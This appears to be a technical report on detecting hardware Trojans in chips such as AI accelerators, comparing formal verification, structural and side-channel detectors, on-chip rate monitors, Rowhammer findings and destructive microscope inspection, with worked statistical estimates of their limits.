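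### Checking the design before manufacture

The methods described so far work only if the trigger fires. An auditor who has the designer's files can instead look for the Trojan's circuitry, regardless of what triggers it.

One approach, unused-circuit analysis, runs the design through its normal tests in simulation and lists any logic that never affected an output, which should include a dormant Trojan. Another, rare-signal analysis, looks for signals that rarely change or that inputs can barely influence. Researchers soon designed Trojans that early versions of these tools did not flag.

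False alarms are another problem, because Trojan-free designs also contain circuits that do little most of the time. *ADVERSARIAL*, a paper on a newer detector (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026), gives the examples of test circuitry and clock gating, which saves power by stopping the clock in idle parts of a chip.

Another option is formal verification, in which software proves mathematically that a design has a given property. A proof covers every input and every sequence of inputs, so it doesn't rely on testing a sample of them. But engineers have to write down the property first. Popryho and colleagues point out that formal verification can replace a trusted reference only if the specification captures everything the design is allowed to do, which is realistic only for restricted kinds of design.

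Their own detector looks for unusual connections. It first rewrites the design as a network of identical two-input AND gates, some with inverted inputs, so that circuits with the same structure look the same. A machine-learning model then learns which connections are typical of that design and ranks every gate by how poorly it fits. The model needs neither a golden reference nor examples of known Trojans. This can work because most of a chip consists of repeated structures, such as the nearly identical slices of an arithmetic unit, and a trigger that taps into one at an odd place stands out.

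The researchers tested it on 14 circuits with inserted Trojans. The average score was 0.84 on a measure called AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen Trojan gate ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5, and two simpler models scored 0.75 and 0.66. (The paper's conclusion gives 0.81 for the new detector, but its results for the individual circuits average 0.84.)

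The largest circuit had 9.87 million gates, of which 171 belonged to Trojans. The top 10% of the ranking contained 90% of the Trojan gates, which is 154 among about 987,000, or one in 6,400. An inspector doesn't need to find all 154, since a single one could lead to the rest, but the paper reports the rank of the first Trojan gate only for much smaller circuits. In a circuit of 1,017 gates, it ranked 34th.

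In Popryho and colleagues' own results, Trojan gates did not always rank near the top, although they write that Trojans are "guaranteed to be concentrated at the top of the ranked list". On two of the benchmark circuits, the top 10% of the ranking contained just 10% and 12% of the Trojan gates, about what picking gates at random would find. On the six larger designs it contained 90% every time, even though the designs ranged from 14,000 gates to almost 10 million. Such uniformity is unusual, and it would be good to see another group repeat the experiment.

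Real chips would be harder to check than the public benchmark circuits, for at least two reasons. The benchmarks lack built-in test circuitry, one of the main sources of false alarms, and modern chips can have tens of billions of gates. The detector's running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the design, so the computation may be feasible, but the top 10% of a ten-billion-gate design is a billion gates. For now, the detector is better suited to choosing where to look first, or to checking one purchased block at a time, than to clearing a whole accelerator.

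Structural detectors have an advantage against rate triggers because using them doesn't require knowing what activates the trigger. A rate trigger made of ordinary logic needs parts that count events and measure time, and those parts are in the design file. In the largest circuit that Popryho and colleagues tested, the counter-based triggers formed an isolated group far from the normal logic. But their paper doesn't list rate triggers among the kinds tested, and it excludes analog Trojans and changes to the layout.

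None of these methods can detect a change made at the foundry, because they examine the designer's code, and a foundry employee can alter the masks without changing that code. A better detector would only confirm more convincingly that the code is clean. A2 assumes this kind of attacker. Popryho and colleagues accept the limit and describe their method as a complement to measurements on finished chips.

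### Rowhammer, a rate-dependent fault that nobody planted

Rowhammer, an unintended fault in computer memory, is good evidence that faults which depend on a rate can get through factory testing. DRAM, the usual kind of computer memory, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every cell regularly, at least once every 64 milliseconds in the type common in the early 2010s. Reading a cell opens the whole row that contains it. If a program makes the memory open the same row over and over, cells in nearby rows leak faster, and some may lose their contents before the next refresh.

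*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of 129 memory modules from the three major manufacturers. In 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 or 2013, repeatedly opening one row flipped bits in nearby rows. The most sensitive cells failed after 139,000 openings.

In the earlier notation for rate triggers, a cell of this kind fails when N(t) − N(t − W) reaches K, where W is the 64 milliseconds between refreshes and K is 139,000. That is about 2.2 million row openings a second. The same number of openings spread over an hour would not make the cell fail, because each refresh restores the lost charge. Ordinary programs rarely approach this rate, but the hardware allows it. A row takes about 50 nanoseconds to open and close, so the maximum is around 1.3 million openings between refreshes, nine times the number that makes the weakest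 cells fail.

The manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that cells can disturb each other, and they screened for such errors after production. Intel filed patent applications about "row hammer" in 2012. The faulty modules still reached customers. Nobody was trying to hide this fault, and a designer who wanted to hide one could presumably make it harder to detect.

The fault also appeared easily once somebody looked for it. Kim and colleagues built test equipment that let them set how often a row opened, and 85% of the modules failed. Testing can therefore find rate-dependent faults, provided the tester thinks to try the right rate.

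GPUs have the same weakness. In July 2025, *GPUHammer*, by a University of Toronto team, reported eight flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 workstation GPU after testing each of four sections of memory for 30 hours. An A100 data-centre GPU and an RTX 3080 laptop GPU showed none. By April 2026 three more attacks had appeared. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes how they used flipped bits in a GPU's memory to take control of the host computer. Two of the three worked only if the computer's IOMMU, which limits the memory that attached devices can reach, was off.

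Nvidia mainly recommended switching on error correction. In these GPUs, it repairs one wrong bit in a small block of data and detects two, but can miss three. Because so few bits had flipped, no one had seen more than one in a block, and error correction was enough.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found between 72,000 and 377,000 flipped bits per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation models, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, with error correction off. These included 387 cases of two wrong bits in one block and two cases of three wrong bits. With error correction on, they still caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour on an A6000, and each error disabled the GPU until someone reset it. They also took full control of the host computer with error correction on, but only when the IOMMU was off.

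The group told Nvidia and the major cloud companies in April 2026, and Nvidia asked for secrecy until 25 August, when it planned to issue a security notice. The researchers' recommended defences include stronger error correction, monitoring of the GPU's error counts, and memory that counts how often each row opens. The last resembles the detector Hou and colleagues built for A2.

Lin and colleagues found no flipped bits on the other GPUs they tried, including the A10, L4, L40, RTX 4090 and the A30, which uses a stacked memory called HBM. They suggest that either these GPUs are not vulnerable, or their built-in protection works differently and a more sophisticated attack would get past it.

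Test results for the A6000 GPU are a reason to keep the second possibility open. In 2025 the Toronto team's tests produced 16 flipped bits per gigabyte on that model. In 2026 a more intensive test of the same model produced more than 114,000, about 7,000 times as many.

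## What side-channel measurements can and cannot see

A functional test can reveal a Trojan only if the trigger fires. With side-channel measurements, auditors look for the physical effects of the extra circuitry, such as a change in power use, delay, heat or radio emission. Even a dormant Trojan has some physical effect, but it may be far smaller than the measurement noise or the ordinary differences between two Trojan-free chips.

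Agrawal and colleagues (2007), in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, set out a procedure that many later methods follow:

1. The tester takes a few chips from a batch, runs a fixed set of inputs through them and records their power use or another physical quantity.
2. The tester takes those chips apart to confirm that they contain no Trojan. Their recordings can then serve as the golden reference, although the chips themselves no longer work.
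3. From the recordings, the tester calculates a fingerprint, which consists of the average and the amount by which clean chips normally differ from it.
4. The tester runs the same inputs through the remaining chips and flags any that fall too far from the average.

The tester chooses how far a chip's measurement can be from the average before flagging it. If measurements of clean chips follow a normal distribution and the limit is three standard deviations, about 27 of every 10,000 clean chips will raise a false alarm. A tighter limit catches smaller Trojans but wastes more time on clean chips.

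In power simulations, Agrawal and colleagues detected Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. They expected that finding smaller ones in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require designing the chips differently. A2-type triggers are smaller. The one Hou and colleagues built takes up 2.6 millionths of its chip, which makes it about 40 times smaller, relative to its host, than the smallest Trojans in those simulations.

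### What a dormant Trojan adds

A dormant Trojan occupies space, and its transistors leak a little current. Its trigger adds load to any wire it monitors, which slightly slows the signal there. Parts of the trigger may switch when the monitored signals change. The payload's activity and its effects on the rest of the chip appear only once the trigger fires.

A Trojan can affect power use much more when active than when dormant. In *Temperature Tracking*, Forte, Bao and Srivastava simulated a communication circuit with a Trojan that blocks transmission. While dormant, the Trojan changed the circuit's total power use by 3%. Once active, it cut power use by 40%, because the transmitter had stopped working.

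Jin and Sullivan, in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits* (2014), found a similar contrast in manufactured chips. They compared 18 clean chips with 18 containing a Trojan that stays unpowered until someone activates it. While the Trojans were dormant, the two groups' power use overlapped completely. When the Trojans were switched on, 16 of the 18 chips showed a measurable jump in power use compared with their own earlier readings.

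A rate trigger cannot switch itself off completely, because it has to keep monitoring for its condition. It therefore always adds to the chip's power consumption, though perhaps very little. Hou and colleagues measured 123.1 milliwatts for their processor both with the Trojan disabled and with it active, and concluded that the Trojan does not increase power consumption. However, they report their readings to the nearest 0.1 milliwatt, which is 200 times the higher of the two power estimates for the original A2, so the experiment could not have detected an increase of the expected size.

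### How many measurements would it take?

A tester can reduce noise by measuring the same thing many times and taking the average. Suppose that a Trojan shifts a chip's power use by d, and that each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of s. If the errors are independent, the average of N measurements has a standard error of s/√N. Requiring the shift to be at least three standard errors gives

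d ≥ 3s/√N

or, rearranged,

N ≥ (3s/d)²

Detecting a shift one-tenth the size of the noise takes 900 measurements. A shift of 1 nanowatt under 1 milliwatt of noise is a millionth the size of the noise, so detecting it would take 9 trillion measurements, or 104 days at a million measurements a second. The temperature trigger in Environmental Rate Manipulation (ERM) has an estimated power below 1 nanowatt, so detecting it would take even longer.

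Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the tester knows the correct value exactly and that the measurement errors are independent. If the tester has to measure a golden chip with the same equipment, each of the two chips needs twice as many measurements. The errors also won't be independent over 104 days, because the room temperature and supply voltage will drift, and averaging does not remove drift.

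The number of measurements needed falls with the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so better equipment can reduce it sharply. Wang, Panoff and colleagues (2024), in *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization*, built a grid of radio-emission sensors into the top layers of a test chip. The grid's signal-to-noise ratio was 41 decibels, compared with 14.3 for a probe held outside the chip. That is about 22 times higher, which by the formula should cut the number of measurements by a factor of about 470. Wang and colleagues needed fewer than ten measurements, and they list more than 10,000 for earlier methods with external probes.

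### Differences between chips

No two chips from the same design are exactly alike, because their transistors vary slightly in size and electrical properties. Engineers call this process variation. If it gives power use a standard deviation of σ from chip to chip, the uncertainty in one chip's average reading is

√(σ² + s²/N)

As N grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the first stays the same. If chips that draw about 100 milliwatts typically differ by 1%, σ is 1 milliwatt. However many times a tester measures one of these chips, they can't tell whether an extra nanowatt came from a Trojan or from a slightly leaky transistor. *Quantification of Power Based Hardware Trojan Detection* calls this variation between chips the main source of failure for side-channel methods.

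If every chip in a batch contains the same Trojan, the tester can average over chips instead. The uncertainty then falls with the square root of the number of chips, but in this example the tester would need 9 trillion of them. The golden reference would also have to come from outside the batch.

Another solution is to compare a chip with itself, as Hoque, Narasimhan and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Golden-Free Hardware Trojan Detection with High Sensitivity Under Process Noise*. The tester runs the same work on the chip at two different times and compares the current it draws. Process variation cancels out because both readings come from the same transistors. Any remaining difference comes from something that changed in between, such as a hidden counter that has advanced. The method would miss a trigger that was in the same state both times, because its effect on the current would also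 cancel out.

Other researchers have tried to detect Trojans from radio emissions without a golden reference. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) notes that most such methods still need either golden data or recordings already labelled as clean or infected. Its method sorts a chip's recordings into statistical groups and looks for a distinct second group. A Trojan that behaves the same way in every recording should therefore produce only one group. A companion method, described in *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026), is for Trojans that are always on.

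### Measuring delay

Testers are more likely to detect a small Trojan by measuring delay than by measuring power. The Trojan uses a negligible share of the chip's total power, but it can account for a noticeable share of the delay along a single signal path of only a few dozen gates.

*LASCA* (Vakil, Behnia and colleagues) starts from the delays that design software predicts for each path. The tester then runs the chip at higher and higher clock speeds until a given path fails, which shows how long the signal really takes. The two figures never match exactly, because designers build in safety margins, the supply voltage fluctuates, and foundries keep improving their processes after releasing the models on which the predictions depend. A neural network learns to correct the predictions for the usual discrepancy, using 48 features of each path, such as its number of gates and the lengths of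 its wires. The tester averages each path's delay over many chips and flags the path if the average exceeds the corrected prediction by more than four standard deviations of the network's error.

This method requires no golden chip. The chips used to train the network may even contain Trojans, because a few infected paths among thousands hardly affect what it learns. But the predictions come from the design files, so the method relies on a trusted design and is suited to finding changes made at the foundry.

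Vakil and colleagues tested it only in simulation, on three benchmark circuits. After sorting the simulated chips by speed, they detected 80% to 89% of the paths with an added payload. They detected triggers less often, because a trigger only adds load to an existing wire, while a payload adds at least one gate to the path. The false alarm rate is unclear because the paper's results mix percentages with fractions. It may have been below 0.4% or between 11% and 39%. Even the lower figure would mean thousands of false alarms in a chip with millions of paths.

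The paper also overstates the benefit of averaging. It gives the error after averaging over N chips as σ/N, but the correct figure is σ/√N. Averaging over the paper's 100 simulated chips therefore reduces random variation by a factor of 10, not 100.

The detection limits in these simulations were 27 to 39 picoseconds. ERM's designers estimate that it adds 114 picoseconds, so a delay test like this might find it if the extra delay fell on a path that the tester measures. That condition may well not hold, because the method times digital paths and ERM's trigger monitors an analog sensor. Hou and colleagues assert that A2 does not affect the delay of any path. By the reasoning in *LASCA*, connecting anything to a wire must slow it a little, and Hou and colleagues report no delay measurements that would show how much.

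### Heat, reflections and impedance

In *Thermal Scans for Detecting Hardware Trojans* (2018), Cozzi, Galliere and Maurine scanned the back of an FPGA with a single infrared sensor. Their equipment cost about $3,500, not counting an oscilloscope. They switched an encryption circuit on and off ten times a second and kept only the part of the heat signal that rose and fell at the same rate. This removes steady background heat, which would otherwise hide small sources. A full map had 160 × 160 points and took about 12 hours.

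The Trojan occupied 4 of the FPGA's 17,280 logic blocks, or 0.023%. When it was far from the encryption circuit, the researchers could see it on the map. When it was in the middle of that circuit, the maps with and without the Trojan looked the same, so they compared them point by point with Welch's t-test:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average readings at one point on the two maps, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of those readings, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of readings. A large t means the difference is unlikely to be noise. The test revealed an extra source of heat close to the Trojan's true position.

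But a full map involves 25,600 such tests. At the 1% significance level the paper mentions, about 256 points would look suspicious by chance, so a tester has to look for clusters rather than single points. The easier experiment also had no process variation, because the same FPGA served as the clean chip with the Trojan off and as the infected chip with it on.

This Trojan kept switching whenever the encryption circuit ran. A trigger that drew only a small steady current would be much harder to find, because the filtering that removes background heat would remove its heat too.

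Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues, in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, looked for dormant Trojans by pointing a radio signal at a chip and recording the reflection. When a transistor switches, it changes how the chip reflects radio waves. That change lasts for the rest of the clock cycle, while the burst of current that causes ordinary radio emission ends almost at once. The researchers measured the strength of the reflection at 35 multiples of the clock frequency and divided each measurement by the one before it. These ratios do not depend on the exact distance between probe and chip, which is difficult to reproduce.

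Researchers recorded a fingerprint from one clean FPGA board, then tested nine other boards, each with a clean circuit and with three different dormant Trojans in turn. They took 20 measurements per board and circuit, and all 720 resulting decisions were correct. In a separate comparison, with the detection threshold set to allow no false alarms, ordinary radio emission revealed 70% of active Trojans but only 15% of dormant ones. Catching every dormant Trojan that way meant also flagging half of the clean measurements.

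These are the best results for dormant Trojans among the methods described here, but the sample was small. Repeated measurements of one board are not independent, so the evidence on false alarms comes from nine boards. If 28% of clean boards raised false alarms, a test of nine clean boards would still produce none 5% of the time. The boards also used FPGAs, so a Trojan could be added without manufacturing a different chip. Nguyen and colleagues planned further tests on chips with fixed circuits.

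Detection also depended on the size of the trigger. It was perfect when the trigger made up 0.27% or 0.15% of the host circuit, but much worse at 0.08%. Halving or quartering the payload made no visible difference. The trigger on Hou and colleagues' chip is about 300 times smaller, relative to its host, than the 0.08% trigger.

A tester can also measure a chip's impedance, as the SenTrojan researchers suggested for sensors. All parts of a chip draw power from a shared network of wires, and added transistors change that network's impedance even if they never switch. In *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis*, Safa, Mosavirik and Tajik (2023) used impedance measurements to spot counterfeit and recycled chips already soldered to a board.

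*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) applies the idea to packages that combine several smaller chips, called chiplets. One trusted chiplet draws power in pulses at chosen frequencies, measures how the shared supply voltage responds, and compares the response with a golden measurement of the same system. The frequencies and sensors can change each time, so an attacker cannot simply replay an old response. The researchers report that the method detected a Trojan and tampering with the layer that connects the chiplets.

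In principle, physical modifications alter a chip's impedance regardless of their size or activity, but a tester also has to be able to measure the change. The same statistical limits apply to impedance as to power, so a trigger the size of one or two logic cells may change the impedance by less than process variation does.

| Method | Reported result | Golden reference | Prospects for a dormant rate trigger |
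|---|---|---|---|
| Supply current (Agrawal and colleagues) | Found Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the circuit, in simulation | Chips that the tester has taken apart | Poor, because process variation hides a tiny current |
| Path delay (Vakil and colleagues) | Found 80% to 89% of paths with payloads, in simulation | The design's predicted delays | Possible, if the trigger loads a path that the tester measures |
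| Infrared scan (Cozzi and colleagues) | Found a Trojan using 0.023% of an FPGA | Heat map of a clean chip | Poor, unless the trigger switches during the scan |
| Radio emission (Nguyen and colleagues) | Found 15% of dormant Trojans | A clean board | Poor |
| Backscattering (Nguyen and colleagues) | Found all full-size dormant Trojans on nine boards | A clean board | Possible, but published triggers are much smaller than those tested |
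| Impedance (Monfared and colleagues) | Found a Trojan and tampering in a package of chiplets | Earlier measurement of a clean system | Possible, since nothing has to switch, but untested at this size |

The last column is an inference from how each method works, since none of these experiments included a rate trigger. Delay, backscattering and impedance measurements look more promising than power or heat measurements because they respond to a circuit's presence or connections and depend less on how much energy it uses.

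### Monitoring chips in use

A monitor built into the chip can keep measuring until a Trojan becomes active, when its effects are largest. Jin and Sullivan proposed one that compares the chip's power use with an upper and a lower limit on almost every clock cycle. Testers set the limits for each chip after manufacture to account for process variation, and store them outside the chip, where the foundry cannot read them.

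Forte and colleagues proposed using the temperature sensors that many processors already have. Their software predicts each temperature from the expected power use and raises an alarm if the prediction errors start to follow a pattern. In simulation, it caught the active Trojan in four of five benchmark circuits within 40 milliseconds and without false alarms. Those four Trojans changed total power use by 28% to 72%. The fifth changed it by only 1.5%. With 32 sensors, the method reported a Trojan in that circuit in 7% of trials whether or not one was active, so an alarm did not indicate whether the Trojan was active. The simulations did not include process variation.

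Wang and colleagues' sensor grid found four active Trojans within 10 milliseconds and added 5% to the chip's area. These Trojans were also large, at 1.1% to 7.6% of the circuit's logic cells. A payload that changes a single bit, like A2's, might not disturb power, heat or radio emission enough for any of these monitors to detect it. The monitors also respond only after the payload has begun to act, which may be too late.

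### A monitor for fast switching

R2D2, a framework by Hou and colleagues, checks for the fast switching that triggers the Trojan rather than for the payload's effects. It counts how often a chosen signal switches in each time window, resetting the count after each one, and interrupts the processor if the count reaches a limit.

The defender has to choose the window's length W and the limit A. If the signal normally switches at a rate of at most f₀, and the trigger needs a rate of f₁, the limit should satisfy

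f₀W < A ≤ f₁W

so that ordinary programs stay below it and an attack reaches it. A short burst may fall across the boundary between two windows, leaving half of its switches in each. To catch such a burst, A should also be no more than half the number of switches that the trigger needs.

The defender has some advantages. R2D2 counts exactly, while an analog trigger varies with temperature and from chip to chip. Privileged software can change W and A after manufacture, so an attacker at the foundry cannot read them from the layout. A false alarm does little harm, because the processor only pauses to check that nobody has altered its security settings. The defender can therefore set the limit close to the normal rate.

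On the manufactured chip, the monitor used about 70 gates for its counters and comparison logic, and about a dozen more to store its settings. It took up 0.0037% of the chip's area, about 14 times as much as the Trojan. The processor used slightly less power when the monitor was active (120.6 milliwatts instead of 121.9) because each alarm made the processor pause.

In simulation, the Trojan needed 180 switches to fire. With the monitor on, the alarm went off first and the Trojan never fired. On the real chip, a test program that switched the guarded signal quickly set off the alarm. These results show that the mechanism works for the one signal it guarded. They are weaker evidence about false alarms, since the paper gives normal switching rates for only one program, which recognises speech.

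Other defences against A2 have followed. *T-TER* (2019) protects selected wires in the layout so that a foundry cannot attach a Trojan to them without leaving detectable signs of tampering. *Eternal-Thing 2.0* (2021) adds an A2 detector to a solar-powered device, and the detector checks one chosen signal for a build-up of voltage. *SPICED* (2024) uses a language model to look for analog Trojans in the design file before manufacture, so it cannot catch a Trojan that the foundry adds later.

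### Does tracking rates close the gap?

It closes the gap for the signals the monitor tracks. A processor has far too many signals to give each its own counter, and an attacker who knew which ones had counters could choose another. Hou and colleagues suggest combining several quiet signals into one counter, and letting the chip's owner choose which signals to guard after manufacture, from a large set of candidates. They checked that the chip had room for the necessary wiring but did not build it.

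Keeping the choice secret works better for someone who owns many chips. Suppose that a trigger could be on any of M signals and that each chip guards m of them, chosen at random. An attacker who fires the Trojan on one chip has a probability of m/M of raising an alarm. On K chips with separate random choices, the probability of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − m/M)^K

If each chip guards 1% of the candidates, an attack on one chip has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, and an attack on 300 chips has a 95% chance of raising at least one. After an alarm, the owner would know to check the other chips from the same source. But a single attack on a carefully chosen machine would probably succeed.

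A foundry that can add a Trojan could also disconnect the monitor's alarm. Hou and colleagues recommend testing the monitor after manufacture by changing its settings, switching the guarded signals at various rates and checking that each alarm arrives on the right clock cycle. To pass these tests with a disconnected alarm, a foundry would have to imitate this behaviour with extra digital circuitry, which would be much easier to find than the original Trojan.

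The monitor protects the chip while it is running, but an auditor cannot use its record to certify that the chip has no Trojan. An alarm means that a signal switched unusually fast, which could be an attack or an odd but harmless program. If a year passes without alarms, nobody switched the guarded signals that fast during that time, but the chip may still contain a Trojan.

Complete coverage is more realistic for memory chips than for processor logic, which has no comparably short list of things to count. A memory chip has a known number of rows, so a counter for each row, which researchers have recommended as a defence against Rowhammer, would cover them all.

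Counting switches would not stop ERM either, because its trigger is a temperature change outside the processor. A monitor could easily calculate the rate of change from successive temperature readings, and most of the sensors already exist. ERM's limit of 0.1 °C per second amounts to half a degree over the five seconds it needs, so the sensor would have to measure differences smaller than that reliably. The defender would also need to know how fast the temperature changes in normal use, which the Irvine group did not measure. Without that figure, nobody can say whether the monitor would give useful warnings or sound every time the equipment warmed up.

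## Physical inspection, which does not depend on the trigger

Every trigger, whether it fires on one 64-bit number or on a signal that switches too fast, is a physical circuit made of parts that the designer did not put in the layout. These parts stay in place while the Trojan is dormant, so an inspector can find a rate trigger by comparing the finished chip with its layout. The inspector doesn't need to switch the chip on, or to know which quantity the trigger monitors or how fast that quantity has to change.

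Dorschel and colleagues recommend microscope inspection of high-security chips, partly because it works "regardless of trigger conditions". The chance of finding a Trojan depends on how clearly the images show the change to the chip and how much of the chip the inspector looks at. Inspection can show only whether the manufactured chip matches the design, which is one of the three audit questions.

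### How the comparison works

Digital logic consists mostly of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that design software arranges in rows. Filler cells, which contain no logic, occupy the gaps. The layout gives the type and position of every cell, so the inspector has to check that the chip's cells match.

The cells lie at the bottom of the chip, beneath many layers of wiring, so Puschner and colleagues photographed them from the back, using a method that destroys the chip. They milled away most of the silicon, etched off the rest with a chemical, and photographed the exposed cells with a scanning electron microscope, which builds up a picture by moving a beam of electrons across a surface.

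Each photograph covers only a tiny area, so the picture of one chip consists of 4,225 photographs, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. Neighbouring photographs overlap by 10%, and software uses the overlaps to join them.

The team then had to line up the picture with the layout. A picture taken from the back is a mirror image, so they had to flip it and sometimes rotate it. Small errors in joining the photographs had also distorted the whole picture into a slight trapezoid. The team corrected this with a perspective transformation, the same operation that straightens a photograph of a page taken at an angle.

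The software then cuts each cell out of the pictures and checks it. Where the layout shows a filler cell, it looks for vias, the small vertical metal connections that appear as bright spots. Vias there suggest that someone added a logic cell. Where the layout shows a logic cell, the software compares its picture with that of another cell of the same type on the same chip, and flags it if the two differ too much. The software therefore uses the layout as the golden reference for where each type of cell belongs, and the chip itself as the reference for what each type looks like.

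### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

Puschner and colleagues tested this on four chips made in 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes, where a smaller number means a newer process with smaller features. They could not alter the finished chips, so they altered the layout files. A red team made ten changes at random positions in each file. A blue team then looked for differences between the file and the chip without knowing what the changes were.

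In four of the ten changes, the altered file had a filler cell where the chip had a logic cell, so it looked to the blue team as if a foundry had added a cell. In the other six, the file had the wrong type of logic cell, as if a foundry had replaced one. One slide in the team's presentation gives the split as six added and four replaced, but the results table and the record of the public dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, both support four added and six replaced.

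| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area in square millimetres | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of analysis | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
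| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three that it missed were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. These are good results, but the samples are small. The team found all 16 added cells, which would have about a 5% chance of happening even if its true detection rate for them were 83%. It found three of the six replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 88%.

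There were 517 false alarms, or one for every 6,600 cells. Dust and other debris caused 161 of them, and a cleaner laboratory would presumably avoid many of these. On the 28 nm chip the team flagged 367 cells to find seven real changes, so an inspector would have to check about 50 cells for each real change. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, told the medical trade fair COMPAMED that people could quickly sort out the few dozen false alarms on the larger chips by hand.

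None of the 40 changes was a working Trojan, let alone one with a rate trigger. However, the blue team found every added cell about the size of one or two standard cells, even at 28 nm, and A2's trigger is about that size. But the trigger is an analog circuit and doesn't look like a standard logic cell, so somebody would have to try the method on a chip that contains such a trigger to find out whether it works there.

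### A second look at the same pictures

Were the three misses due to poor pictures or to the cells themselves? Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the published pictures in 2026 to find out. Their method ignores most of the picture and uses only the positions of the vias. For each type of cell, the software lines up 50 examples, keeps the vias that appear in most of them, and so produces a clean map of what that type should look like. It then scores how well two cells match:

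similarity = matching vias / (matching vias + vias without a match)

If 12 vias match and four do not, the similarity is 12/16, or 0.75. The software flags a cell if some other type fits it clearly better than the type named in the layout. Comparing types makes the method less sensitive to noise, because a false bright spot usually worsens the match with every type without changing which one fits best.

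The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the blue team had missed. It produced 30 false alarms at 90 nm, 16 at 40 nm and 91 at 28 nm, but more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the software mistook bright flaws in the pictures for vias. The paper says the method reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but its table shows a reduction on only two. At 40 nm, the number rose from 11 to 16.

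This was a less demanding test than the original because three of the researchers had taken part in the earlier study, including Thorben Moos, who had altered the layout files, and the paper doesn't describe the reanalysis as blind. At 28 nm, the reanalysis took longer than the original analysis. The software ran for about 23 hours on a laptop and manual checks took another two to four hours, compared with about four hours for the original.

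The reanalysis suggests that better pictures alone will not solve the problem. In all four cell libraries, the researchers found cells with different functions that nobody could reliably tell apart in pictures of this kind. Cells also looked more alike on average at 28 nm than in the older processes. The researchers expect cells to look even more alike as features shrink, though one 28 nm library is weak evidence for a trend.

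### How long would a large chip take?

The largest AI accelerators use dies (single pieces of silicon) of around 800 square millimetres. The 28 nm chip took 36 hours for 0.962 square millimetres, or 37.4 hours per square millimetre. At that speed, an 800-square-millimetre die would take

800 × 37.4 ≈ 30,000 hours

or almost three and a half years on one microscope running day and night. The other chips give quite different answers, from 10,000 hours at the speed of the 65 nm chip to 40,000 at the speed of the 40 nm chip. Imaging time evidently depends on the microscope's settings as well as on the size of the features.

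The analysis would take longer too. If false alarms were as common as on the 28 nm chip, inspecting 800 square millimetres would produce about 300,000 of them. An inspector who spent one minute on each would need 5,000 hours.

Modern accelerators have much smaller features than any of these four chips. To show a feature half as wide equally well, each pixel has to be half as wide, which means four times as many pixels. The estimate also covers only the layer that contains the cells. To check the wiring, an inspector has to photograph the layers above it too, removing them one at a time. A rough formula for the total is

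T ≈ 37.4 × A × r² × L / b hours

where A is the area in square millimetres, r is how many times narrower the pixels have to be, L is the number of layers, and b is the number of electron beams working at once. With pixels a third as wide and a single beam, one layer of the 800-square-millimetre die would take about 270,000 hours. A microscope with 50 beams, each as fast as the original one, would reduce that to 5,400 hours, or about seven months. Ten layers would take 54,000 hours, though this is probably too high because the upper layers have coarser wiring and need fewer pixels.

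Failure-analysis laboratories are working on ways to inspect chips physically. *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits* (DiBattista, Chivas et al., 2025) describes how to strip an entire 10 nm chip layer by layer. The method grinds the silicon down to less than 5 micrometres, removes the rest with a gas, and then takes off the wiring with a beam of argon ions. Ultraviolet light given off during this last step shows when to stop. The layers are so thin at this size that an uneven beam can cut through one layer in some places while leaving part of the layer above it in others. A multi-beam microscope photographs each exposed layer. The paper shows that inspectors can reach the structure of such a chip, but it does not report a search for Trojans.

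Many accelerators also contain several dies in one package, so these numbers apply to each die separately. The memory beside the processor comes in stacks of thin dies bonded together, and an inspector has to separate them or remove one to reach the next. A package with six stacks of eight memory dies would add 48 dies to inspect. Each type of die needs its own layout as a reference, and the layouts may belong to different companies. Memory is easier to inspect in one respect, because most of it is the same small cell repeated many times, so an odd one should stand out.

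Smaller chips are quicker to inspect. The Irvine group's figures for its temperature trigger, ERM, imply a chip of at least 28 square millimetres. Inspecting 28 square millimetres at the speed of the 28 nm study would take about 1,050 hours, or six weeks, which is too slow for checking every inverter but feasible for one suspicious chip.

### How many chips would an auditor have to destroy?

The method destroys the chips it inspects, so an auditor who checked every chip would have none left to use. Becker told COMPAMED that the method can detect Trojans but cannot supply chips guaranteed to be free of them. He thought inspecting a few randomly chosen chips from a production batch could still rule out Trojans in it with high probability.

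Suppose that a fraction f of a large number of chips contains a Trojan and that inspection always finds it. If an auditor picks k chips at random, the probability of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − f)^k

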